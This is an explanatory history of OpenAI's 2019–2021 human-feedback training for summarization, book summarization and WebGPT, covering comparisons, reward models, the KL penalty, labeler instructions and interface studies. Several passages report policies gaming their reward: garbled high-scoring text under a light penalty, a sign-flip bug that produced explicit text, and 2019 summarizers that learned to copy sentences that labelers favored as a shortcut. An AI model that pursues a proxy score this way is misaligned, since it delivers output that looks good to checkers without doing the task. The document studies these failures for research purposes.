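# OpenAI's early human feedback campaigns for summarization and WebGPT, 2019 to 2021

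## What the campaigns were and how comparisons train a model

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI paid people, called labelers, to read texts written by its language models and pick the best one. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI trained a second model on the labelers' choices to score new texts roughly as a labeler would, then trained the language model to write texts that scored well. This method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of building chat assistants.

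The method of training a model on human comparisons came out of work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs on a person's choices between pairs of short stretches of behavior. OpenAI did that work with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to DeepMind (2017), about 900 pieces of human feedback were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

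Four papers applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a book passage in a cheerful tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. The results were mixed. In OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (19 September 2019), the researchers described their summarizers as only "smart copiers" because the models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source.

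*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) dropped the style tasks and concentrated on short summaries of Reddit posts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) moved on to whole novels. Its model summarized a book in passages of about 600 tokens, then summarized the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, so a labeler could judge any step without reading all of it. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a model answered questions with the help of a search engine. It used a text-only browser to collect quotations from web pages, which it cited in its answer for labelers to check.

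| Project | Released | Model sizes (parameters) | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | 774 million | Continuations of 24 tokens; summaries of up to 75 tokens |
| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Summaries of fewer than 48 tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | September 2021 | 6 and 175 billion | Summaries of at most 128 to 384 tokens at each step |
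| Nakano and colleagues | December 2021 | 760 million, 13 and 175 billion | Paragraph-length answers with cited passages |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual rough measure of a model's size. The largest model of 2021 had more than 200 times as many parameters as the model of 2019.

### Why researchers wanted human judgments

Researchers usually taught a language model a task by imitation. They gathered examples of people doing the task and trained the model to make those examples as probable as possible. A model trained only this way is called a supervised baseline. The later projects started from supervised baselines and compared their results against them.

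Stiennon and colleagues saw several faults in training a model by imitation. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the examples, including careless ones. When the model writes on its own, its text can stray from anything in its training data, which lowers the quality. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plainer account of the same project, adds that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure.

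Researchers could instead have trained a model against an automatic score. The common one for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written summary of the same text. ROUGE is easy to compute but tracks quality poorly. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched labelers' choices between two summaries from a supervised baseline about 57% of the time. For two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. By comparison, two labelers made the same choice about 72% of the time.

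Lead-3 is a summary made by copying the first three sentences of a text. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues measured an average ROUGE score of 31.6 for lead-3 on news articles, and 31.1 for a supervised baseline trained on the full set of human-written news summaries. It is hard to know what to conclude from a half-point difference between a trained model and a rule with no learning.

### The training loop

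The loop begins when researchers take an input, such as a Reddit post, and sample several texts for it from the policy, which is the language model in training. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four candidates at a time. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, often from different sources. A pair might contain a summary from the current policy and either one from the supervised baseline or the one the post's author had written.

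A labeler then reads the input and the candidates and picks the best one, which is called a comparison. Researchers asked for comparisons rather than grades because people in the early experiments of Ziegler and colleagues struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

Next comes the reward model, the second model mentioned above. It starts as a copy of the language model, but in place of the layer that predicts the next token it has one that puts out a single number, r(x, y), the score of text y as a response to input x. For a choice between two texts, Stiennon and colleagues trained it to minimize

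loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, other) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When z is the first text's score minus the second's, σ(z) is the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first text. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the labeler's choice, and it grows quickly as that probability approaches 0.

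Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 1.5 and summary B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will prefer A about 73% of the time. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. With a gap of 0, the model predicts an even split, and with a gap of 3, it predicts that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring summary about 95% of the time.

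This formula depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. For the four-way choices of 2019, Ziegler and colleagues calculated the predicted chance that a labeler picks a text as e^r for that text divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two texts, this reduces to the sigmoid. Nakano and colleagues let labelers call a tie, which counted as half a preference for each text.

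Researchers then hold the reward model fixed and train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring texts become more likely. All the projects that took this step used proximal policy optimization (PPO). No labeler takes part at this stage. In 2020 each policy wrote a million summaries during training, and the reward model that scored them had learned from about 65,000 comparisons.

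That ratio is also the weak point. The reward model is a reasonable guide only to texts like the ones that labelers compared, and a policy that searches hard enough will find odd texts that score well for no good reason. Researchers therefore subtracted a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started from:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to text y, ρ(y|x) is the probability the starting model assigns to it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm over the texts the policy writes. If the two models assign a text the same probability, the logarithm is 0 and nothing is deducted from the score. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 14 from its supervised baseline, with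 β at 0.05, so the average deduction was 0.7 points. By the sigmoid, a lead of 0.7 points corresponds to a predicted preference of about 67%, which gives some idea of how much better a text had to score to offset the deduction.

The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing. In the 2019 style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

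To test the effect of too light a penalty, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of values of β against an earlier reward model. As the penalty got lighter, labelers liked the summaries better at first and then much less, while the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. OpenAI published a sample from the light-penalty end of the range. A 28-year-old had asked Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and the summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???"

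Once the policy has changed, its texts differ from those the labelers judged, so researchers repeat the labeling and training. Ziegler and colleagues used online collection for their summarizers, gathering labels on the policy's latest output during training and refitting the reward model 19 times. From 2020 on, Stiennon and colleagues and then Wu and colleagues preferred batch collection, gathering a large set of labels and then training before gathering the next set. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from, and retrained on every label collected so far.

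A reward model can be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, researchers draw n texts from a model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This takes no further training but multiplies the computation for every answer by n. It also stays closer to the underlying model than PPO did. The divergence of a best-of-n policy from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, about 3.2 for n = 64, against 14 to 18 for the final PPO policies of 2020. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to produce texts for labelers and to test ROUGE. For the test, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries, once by ROUGE and once by the reward model. Labelers' preference for the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped rising sooner, and at a much lower level.

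For WebGPT, the simpler method, best-of-n selection, worked better than reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to those of the same model trained only on demonstrations (human examples of the task) 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of the version trained by reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations because it added little to best-of-n. They thought one cause might be that their comparisons came mostly from imitation and best-of-n models, which would have made the reward model more robust to best-of-n selection than to reinforcement learning with PPO.

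### The source texts

Most of the texts that the labelers judged came from Reddit. The TL;DR dataset pairs Reddit posts with short summaries written by the people who posted them, often under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The original collection holds about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide, posts longer than 512 tokens, and everything outside a list of forums that a general reader could understand. They used the remaining 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, where the policy needs only the post.

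The researchers also needed decent summaries for the supervised baselines. They dropped summaries with a certain amount of profanity and kept only those of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, with about 5% held back for testing. The length limits were mainly meant to keep length from swaying judgments of quality, but they also seem to have removed weaker writing. The reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average than the kept ones. Under the sigmoid, that gap means the model predicted that labelers would prefer a kept summary more than 62% of the time.

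The remaining posts covered a narrow range of subjects. The forum r/relationships supplied 54% of the training posts, and about two thirds of the dataset dealt with relationships or advice about them. r/Cooking supplied 114 posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this raised doubts about how general their models were, but were somewhat reassured by how well the models summarized news articles without any training on news summaries.

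The news articles came from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs articles with the bullet-point "highlights" that the two sites printed alongside them. Ziegler and colleagues trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues used it only for testing, because their labelers rated lead-3 above the highlights, at 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Lead-3 simply copies an article's first three sentences, so a model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have done no better than copying. Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, which explained part of the gap, but they still came out slightly ahead after an adjustment for length. The researchers then reviewed 143 of these judgments themselves. In 20 of them the labeler had preferred lead-3 by three points or more, mostly because of faults in the highlights. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the editor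 assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

For the book project, Wu and colleagues used a subset of the books in GPT-3's training data, mostly fiction and averaging more than 100,000 words. They chose stories because they expected them to be the hardest books to summarize, and they asked labelers to skip anything that was not a narrative.

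WebGPT's questions also came mostly from Reddit. Nakano and colleagues drew 98% of their comparisons from *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built from 270,000 threads on the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer questions in simple terms. The rest came from trivia questions, school science questions and a small fact-checking set. When a post's title was not phrased as a question, such as "gravity", the researchers put "Explain: " in front of it. They also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy answers from those sites.

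## What labelers saw and chose between

The researchers showed labelers four candidates in 2019 and two in 2020, when they also began asking how sure labelers were of each choice. They gave the 2020 labelers longer instructions and asked them to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post.

### Best of four

Ziegler and colleagues recorded each comparison as an input x, four texts y₀ to y₃, and a number b from 0 to 3 for the labeler's choice. Usually one model wrote all four texts, so they could be very similar. To make the texts easier to judge, they sampled summaries until they got one with a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens, then cut it off there. They did the same with the style continuations, cutting at a period between the 16th and 24th tokens, so labelers seldom saw a text that stopped mid-sentence.

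In 2019, OpenAI offered labelers four candidates at a time because much of the work is reading the input. A Reddit post could run to 500 tokens and a summary to 75. At those lengths, a labeler who picks the best of four reads 800 tokens and settles three pairs, since the chosen summary beats each of the others. With two candidates, the labeler reads 650 tokens and settles one pair. Picking only the best, as the 2019 labelers did, leaves the order of the other three unknown. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that people who also name the worst of four items settle five of the six possible pairs.

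Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model to these choices by minimizing

loss = −log [ e^r(x, y_b) / ( e^r(x, y₀) + e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂) + e^r(x, y₃) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the text the labeler picked. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimizing that version would train the model to score the labelers' choices low. Suppose the four scores are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The top text then has a probability of about 0.51, and the loss is 0.67 if the labeler picks it. If the labeler picks the text with score 0, which has a probability of 0.11, the loss is 2.17. A model that scored all four equally would have a loss of 1.39 whichever text the labeler picked. Each training step raises the score of the chosen text and lowers the other three, with the largest reductions for those the model had scored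 highest.

Statisticians call the two-text version of this formula the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this model gives every item a hidden strength and treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of it. In the four-way version, the odds between any two candidates depend only on their own scores, whatever else is on the screen. That is a rough approximation when two candidates are nearly identical. A labeler who likes both has to pick one, and the formula counts the choice as a preference over the other.

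### Why the researchers gave up ratings

In an earlier version of the 2019 task, labelers rated each text from 1 to 10. Ratings can give more information per label than a choice, because they rank all the candidates and show how far apart they are. But people had trouble rating consistently, and Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to tell good labelers from bad ones.

Two careful labelers could rank the same texts identically but give them different scores, because one used the range from 6 to 8 and the other the range from 2 to 9. The researchers often saw good labelers differ in this way, with some added noise, so they had to rescale each person's scores before comparing them. Ratings also made careless work hard to catch. The labeling company, Scale AI, checked its workers by mixing in items on which trusted labelers had already agreed. If most of the right answers are 7 or 8, someone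 who enters 7 every time without reading will usually be close, whereas someone who picks one of four texts at random will match the trusted answer only a quarter of the time.

The scores also drifted. As the policy changed, labelers adjusted to its new outputs, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same thing as a 7 at the start. This was a problem because the researchers retrained the reward model on old and new labels together. Choices among texts on the same screen are less affected, since the labeler judges all of them at the same time and by the same standard.

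Stiennon and colleagues kept to comparisons in 2020, citing in support work by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems. A year later, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues tested ratings and choices on summaries in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021). They took 100 articles from each of two news datasets, with four model-written summaries of each article. Crowd workers judged how well the summaries kept to the facts, either by rating each one from 1 to 5 or by picking the best and worst of the four. The researchers split the judgments into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed about which models were better. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the correlation was 0.46 for ratings and 0.88 for choices. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, it was 0.93 for ratings and 0.90 for choices.

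Tang and colleagues think the results differ between the datasets because the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were all fairly consistent with the facts, so workers rated many of them 4 or 5, while a forced choice made workers look for differences. The XSum summaries varied more, so workers could distinguish them by rating. OpenAI's candidates often came from a single model and were probably more like the CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Tang and colleagues also asked 43 workers to repeat their work a week later, and their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points.

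In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), Steen and Markert found that ranking summaries was more reliable than rating them for judging coherence, but not for judging repetition, where most summaries received the top score of 7. Comparisons also don't record how good the candidates are. If all four are bad, the labeler must still pick a best one, and the record looks the same as if all four had been excellent.

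### Two summaries and a nine-point scale

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries, A and B, and asked them to mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. The released data store each answer as a choice, 0 or 1, and a confidence value. That value runs from confidence in A to confidence in B, though it is easy to misread as running from unsure to sure.

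Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 project with openly available models. They tested their reward models on the released comparisons and sorted the results by confidence value. They took 1 to mean very low confidence and found it odd that their models predicted those choices so well. The results for their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, suggest another reading:

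| Confidence value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model matches labeler | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Accuracy is highest at both ends of the confidence scale and falls toward the middle, and no comparison has the value 5. One would expect this if 1 meant certainty about one summary, 9 certainty about the other, and 5 no preference. The sample record that Stiennon and colleagues published with the data also fits, since it pairs a choice of the second summary with a confidence of 8. Dropping the low values as doubtful would remove some of the most certain labels in the set.

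The reward model's training loss used only the labeler's choice, not the confidence value, so a hesitant preference counted as much as a firm one. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

In a Google study, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained employees judge sets of five summaries. With the old interface they picked the best one. With a new one they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, and could highlight words to see where they recurred. The average kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new. Part of the gap was probably unfamiliarity, since the employees had used the old interface for six months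 and had never used the new one, and kappa for the new one rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Gooding and colleagues complained that earlier papers, including OpenAI's, gave little detail about how researchers designed their labeling interfaces.

### Notes written before reading the post

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. A labeler who has just read the post cannot easily judge this, because they fill gaps from memory without noticing. Under the 2019 instructions, a good summary "makes sense on its own", but labelers had to read the text first.

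The 2020 team reversed the order and had labelers read the summaries before the post. For each summary, labelers wrote a "naive interpretation", a short note of what it seemed to mean. They then read the post and compared the two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues reported from experience that the notes brought out ambiguities labelers might have missed if they had read the post first, but did not quantify the benefit.

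The published sample record shows what the notes looked like. In one example, a Reddit user in the Netherlands drove into an intersection where another driver had priority, and the other car hit theirs and pushed it into a street light. The user believed the other driver had been speeding and wanted an investigation. One summary, from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, mentioned "2-3m damage", jammed doors and "driving way faster than usual", but didn't make clear who had been driving fast. The labeler wrote, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The other summary, written by the user, said they suspected the other driver of speeding but could not prove it. The labeler wrote, "Unclear what happened."

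The labeler found both summaries hard to follow and, after reading the post, preferred the user's own with a confidence of 8. The model's summary also misreported the two or three meters that the car slid as a measure of damage, an error nobody could detect without the post. Labelers could edit their notes after reading the post, so the notes don't reliably record first impressions. Some comparisons in the released data have no notes.

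### What labelers were told to look for

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave labelers only a few lines of instruction for each task. The 2020 team replaced these with a much fuller document for Reddit posts.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of a good summary | Useful and good in general; accurate on the important points; makes sense on its own | Essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items |
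| Faults named separately | Information that is not in the text | None in the main list |
| Supporting material | About 100 example comparisons, supplied to Scale AI | An introduction to Reddit and its slang, an example comparison, sample naive interpretations |

For news articles, the 2019 instructions listed one more fault, quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. They did not mention copying, and this omission had a large effect on the summarizers.

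In the 2020 list, essence meant that the summary represents the post well, and clarity meant that a reader can easily follow it. Accuracy meant that it contains the same information as the post. Purpose meant that it does the same job, so a request for advice remains a request for advice. Concision and style came last. Stiennon and colleagues gave no numerical weights. They told labelers that there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another, and that labelers would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

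Accuracy came third in the 2020 list, behind clarity, which is a little surprising because invented information was the only fault that the 2019 instructions named for Reddit summaries. Concision came fifth, and OpenAI later reported that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. The order of the list may not have caused that preference, but labelers who followed the list had little reason to resist it.

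Even a short instruction to labelers could strongly affect a model. For the cheerful-text task, Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to weigh the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward text the reward model scored lowest while keeping it close to natural language. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

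### Ratings on four axes

Ratings came back in 2020, but for testing models rather than training them. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to score summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities, which they called axes:

| Axis | What the labeler judged | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How easy the summary is to understand on its own | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
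| Accuracy | Whether its facts match the post | At least one substantial statement that the post does not support | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
| Coverage | How much of the important information it includes | At least one necessary piece is missing | All the important information is there |
| Overall quality | How well it represents the post | Acceptable, with much room for improvement | Excellent |

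Labelers could give a summary at most 5 for accuracy if it contained anything, however small, that the post did not mention or that contradicted the post. For news articles, OpenAI told labelers to care less about smooth sentences, because editors had written the CNN/Daily Mail summaries as bullet points, and less about whether the summary matched the intent of the article.

The researchers used ratings on news partly because summaries from their Reddit-trained models were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made direct comparison difficult. The old objections to ratings also matter less when researchers average many scores to rank a few finished models. Steen and Markert found low agreement on individual summaries but consistent scores for whole systems once they averaged over many people.

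One published rating concerns a Daily Mail article about the footballer Moussa Sissoko, who had been sent off in a match at Liverpool. The labeler was judging the newspaper's own highlights and gave them 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 2 for coherence and 3 overall. In the comments, the labeler objected that the highlights put Newcastle 13th in the table, which the article never mentioned, and that they used a remark about future matches as if it concerned this one. With these errors, the rule allowed at most a 5 for accuracy, and the labeler could have given a 4 by judging one of them substantial.

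### A comparison that split the labelers

Most of these rules are easy to apply when one summary is plainly better, but often neither is. Stiennon and colleagues published one comparison, chosen at random, about a dog owner in San Diego who worried about the side effects of Comfortis, the only flea treatment they had found that worked. One summary wrongly included Comfortis among the products to which fleas were becoming resistant. The other began by claiming that nothing had worked, and the labeler had to decide which mistake was worse.

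They also picked a harder case from ten comparisons that labelers had disagreed on. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and her future mother-in-law was coming to help. She was afraid that she would cry and that her mother-in-law would feel unappreciated. She was also struggling to organize her bridal party, since her best friend lived in another state and her sister felt entitled to be maid of honor.

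In summary A, the poster has doubts about trying on wedding dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she thinks she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues considered A inaccurate because she never explicitly expresses doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B entirely accurate but too narrow to capture the essence of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

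The 2019 instructions would not have settled this. They treat both A's inclusion of information that is not in the post and B's omission of important points as faults, but they don't rank the two. The 2020 list leans toward A, since essence comes first and accuracy third. On the four axes, A could score at most 5 for accuracy but would beat B on coverage. Coverage correlated closely with the overall score across the models that Stiennon and colleagues tested, which also favors A. Even B's accuracy is debatable, because the woman worried that she might cry and B says she expects to.

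If the reward model learned from all seven votes, its best prediction would be a four-in-seven chance that a labeler prefers A, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.29 points. But researchers usually collected one label per comparison, so a case like this would normally enter the data as a plain win for one side, depending on who judged it. Nobody ever wrote down how much accuracy a labeler would give up for coverage, so the reward model would have to infer it from thousands of such labels.

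Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that they themselves struggled to choose consistently between texts with different faults. They suggested asking labelers to describe or correct a summary's problems, because two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has found a real one. The 2020 team tried something similar on a small scale. They had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions. Those people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, while two labelers agreed on ordinary comparisons 72% of the time. Part of that difference is to be expected, since the edits were meant to improve the summaries.

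## How the 2019 labelers came to reward copying

Ziegler and colleagues had their clearest success on the two style tasks, where labelers judged a single quality. Their summarizers used twelve times as many labels and turned out worse, although labelers voted strongly in their favor.

### Cheerful and vivid text

Ziegler and colleagues first ran the method with a program in place of the labelers. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and used it to pick the most positive of the four continuations. Since they knew the true score, they could check how many choices the method needed. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. When they left out the KL penalty, the policy wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and its output scored 99.97% positive on average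 on the classifier.

With human labelers, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy that people preferred to the starting model. For each of 1,024 book excerpts, the researchers sampled two continuations from the trained policy and two from the starting model, then asked three labelers to choose the best of the four. A majority preferred the trained policy's text 88% of the time on the cheerful task and 86% on the descriptive one. Policies trained on 20,000 comparisons did about as well as those trained on 5,000, winning 52% and 53% of the time against them. Labelers also preferred the 5,000-comparison cheerful policy to one trained on the Amazon classifier 77% of the time, so it learned something from human choices that the review scores did not provide.

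In one published excerpt, three characters walk up to a police counter. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?" After training, all three sample continuations have an officer smiling at the visitors, and in one his eyes twinkle. A smile is an easy way to make a scene cheerful, but it fits what labelers were asked for, and nobody seems to have considered the result a failure. The researchers suggested that these tasks need little data because language models learn to recognize sentiment from very few labels.

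Online collection, in which labelers judge the policy's latest texts while it trains, also had no clear advantage on the style tasks. Offline collection gathers every label beforehand on texts from the starting model. The offline policy won 50% of the cheerful comparisons against the online policy and 48% of the descriptive ones.

### Summaries made of copied sentences

For summarization, the researchers trained three policies online, on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, and a fourth offline on 60,000. All four started from GPT-2 and were trained without human-written summaries. The researchers also trained a fifth policy on 60,000 labels, starting from the supervised baseline, which had been trained on human-written summaries.

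The main policy, trained with 60,000 online labels and no supervised training, learned to copy sentences from the source text. OpenAI published the share of each model's sentences that did not appear in the source; the rest were copied. The researchers also read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted how many summaries made only statements the source supported.

| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
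|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 1% | 3% | no count | no count |

Thirty texts is a small sample, but the gap between 26 and 8 is much too wide to be due to chance. The paper's text gives the copying policy's accuracy as 90% and 95%, but the counts give 87% and 97%. The supervised baseline paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

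In one randomly chosen Reddit example, a musician wrote a long post about the singer Emma Blackery, opening with a paragraph about why the post was on Reddit and not YouTube. The copying policy skipped that paragraph and reproduced the next few sentences, dropping one word. The supervised baseline wrote, "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why." The musician was actually jealous of her ability and had no clue why her music was so moving.

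The copying policies usually skipped greetings, filler and labels at the start of a text. On Reddit, the policy began its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". On news, the rate fell from 77.6% to 1.4% for articles with a colon in the first three words, which usually marks a label like "Winner:". The researchers therefore called the policies smart copiers. This behavior is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-2 also avoided these openings before any fine-tuning, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

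Labelers liked the results very much. For each pairing, the researchers took 1,024 texts and had three labelers choose between two summaries of each.

| Pairing | Reddit: first one wins | News: first one wins |
|---|---|---|
| Copying policy against GPT-2 before training | 96% | 91% |
| Copying policy against supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Copying policy against supervised baseline, then human feedback | 80% | 74% |
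| Copying policy against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Copying policy against lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

These figures count the texts on which a majority of labelers chose a summary, which makes a consistent preference look stronger than it is. If each of three labelers independently chose a given summary 80% of the time, it would win 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, of the texts. On the same assumption, a 96% win rate means that a single labeler chose the copying policy's summary over one written by a person about 88% of the time, which is still very lopsided.

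ROUGE, the automatic word-overlap score, put the copying policy below the supervised baseline on both datasets (11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit, 28.7 against 31.1 on news) and ranked the policy with both kinds of training highest of all the trained models. But on Reddit, labelers preferred the copying policy to that one by 80% to 20%.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Under the 2019 instructions, labelers were to penalize invented information, but the instructions did not mention copying. GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences before fine-tuning, and those summaries were accurate. On this view, labelers chose them because they were following the instructions, and fine-tuning made copying more common until the policy did little else.

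This explains why the copying policy beat the other models, which all made far more mistakes, but not why human-written summaries did so badly. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they found those summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Labelers who wanted accuracy should then have had no strong reason to prefer the copies, yet on Reddit they preferred them by 96% to 4%.

The other explanation is that labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. To check a paraphrase, a labeler has to compare its meaning with the source text, whereas a copied sentence is easy to spot. OpenAI wrote that labelers want to work fast and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler following this rule would pass over even good human-written summaries, because they almost never repeat a sentence from the source.

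Models that copied more were also more accurate, so labelers' choices between models don't show whether they checked the facts or looked for copied sentences. Comparisons with human-written summaries can show this, but only if those summaries are accurate. The researchers gave their impression of how many were accurate but published no count. They inferred from the votes that labelers were using copying as a shortcut, and did not observe them at work.

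The shortcut doesn't by itself explain why lead-3 beat the copying policy 60% of the time on news. The policy copied 98% of its sentences straight from the article, so a labeler looking for copies would have had little reason to prefer lead-3. Perhaps three consecutive sentences read better than three from different places, or perhaps copies are easiest to recognize when they come from the article's opening.

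Later work suggests that the human-written news summaries deserved part of their low rank. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included six of the eight 2019 researchers, supervised their labelers much more closely, and those labelers still rated lead-3 above the human-written highlights. When the team reviewed the judgments, they generally agreed with the labelers, because they found highlights that left out key points or added facts from outside the article. This seems to conflict with the 2019 statement that the human-written summaries were accurate. But the later preference was milder. Labelers rated lead-3 higher by three points or more on 20 of 143 articles, and rated the highlights higher by a similar margin on 7. In 2019, lead-3 won 89% of the time. A forced choice with majority voting can turn a modest preference into a large margin, so the two results may be closer than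 they look.

People outside OpenAI reached similar conclusions about the same dataset. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) reports that human judges scored a model's summaries above the highlights, some of which were poor. According to *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), researchers had largely ignored the quality of the highlights because the highlights were useful for training. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) still makes the complaint, citing evidence that poor human-written summaries weaken the link between automatic scores and human preferences.

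Paid labelers do seem to prefer human-written summaries when those are better. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) describes a test on 100 articles sampled from XSum and DUC2003, two other news datasets. Labelers gave the human-written summaries the highest scores for both readability and relevance, above a summary copied from the start of the article. But they were scoring summaries rather than choosing the best of several, and they didn't need to check facts to judge readability or relevance, so they had less reason to favor copied text as a shortcut.

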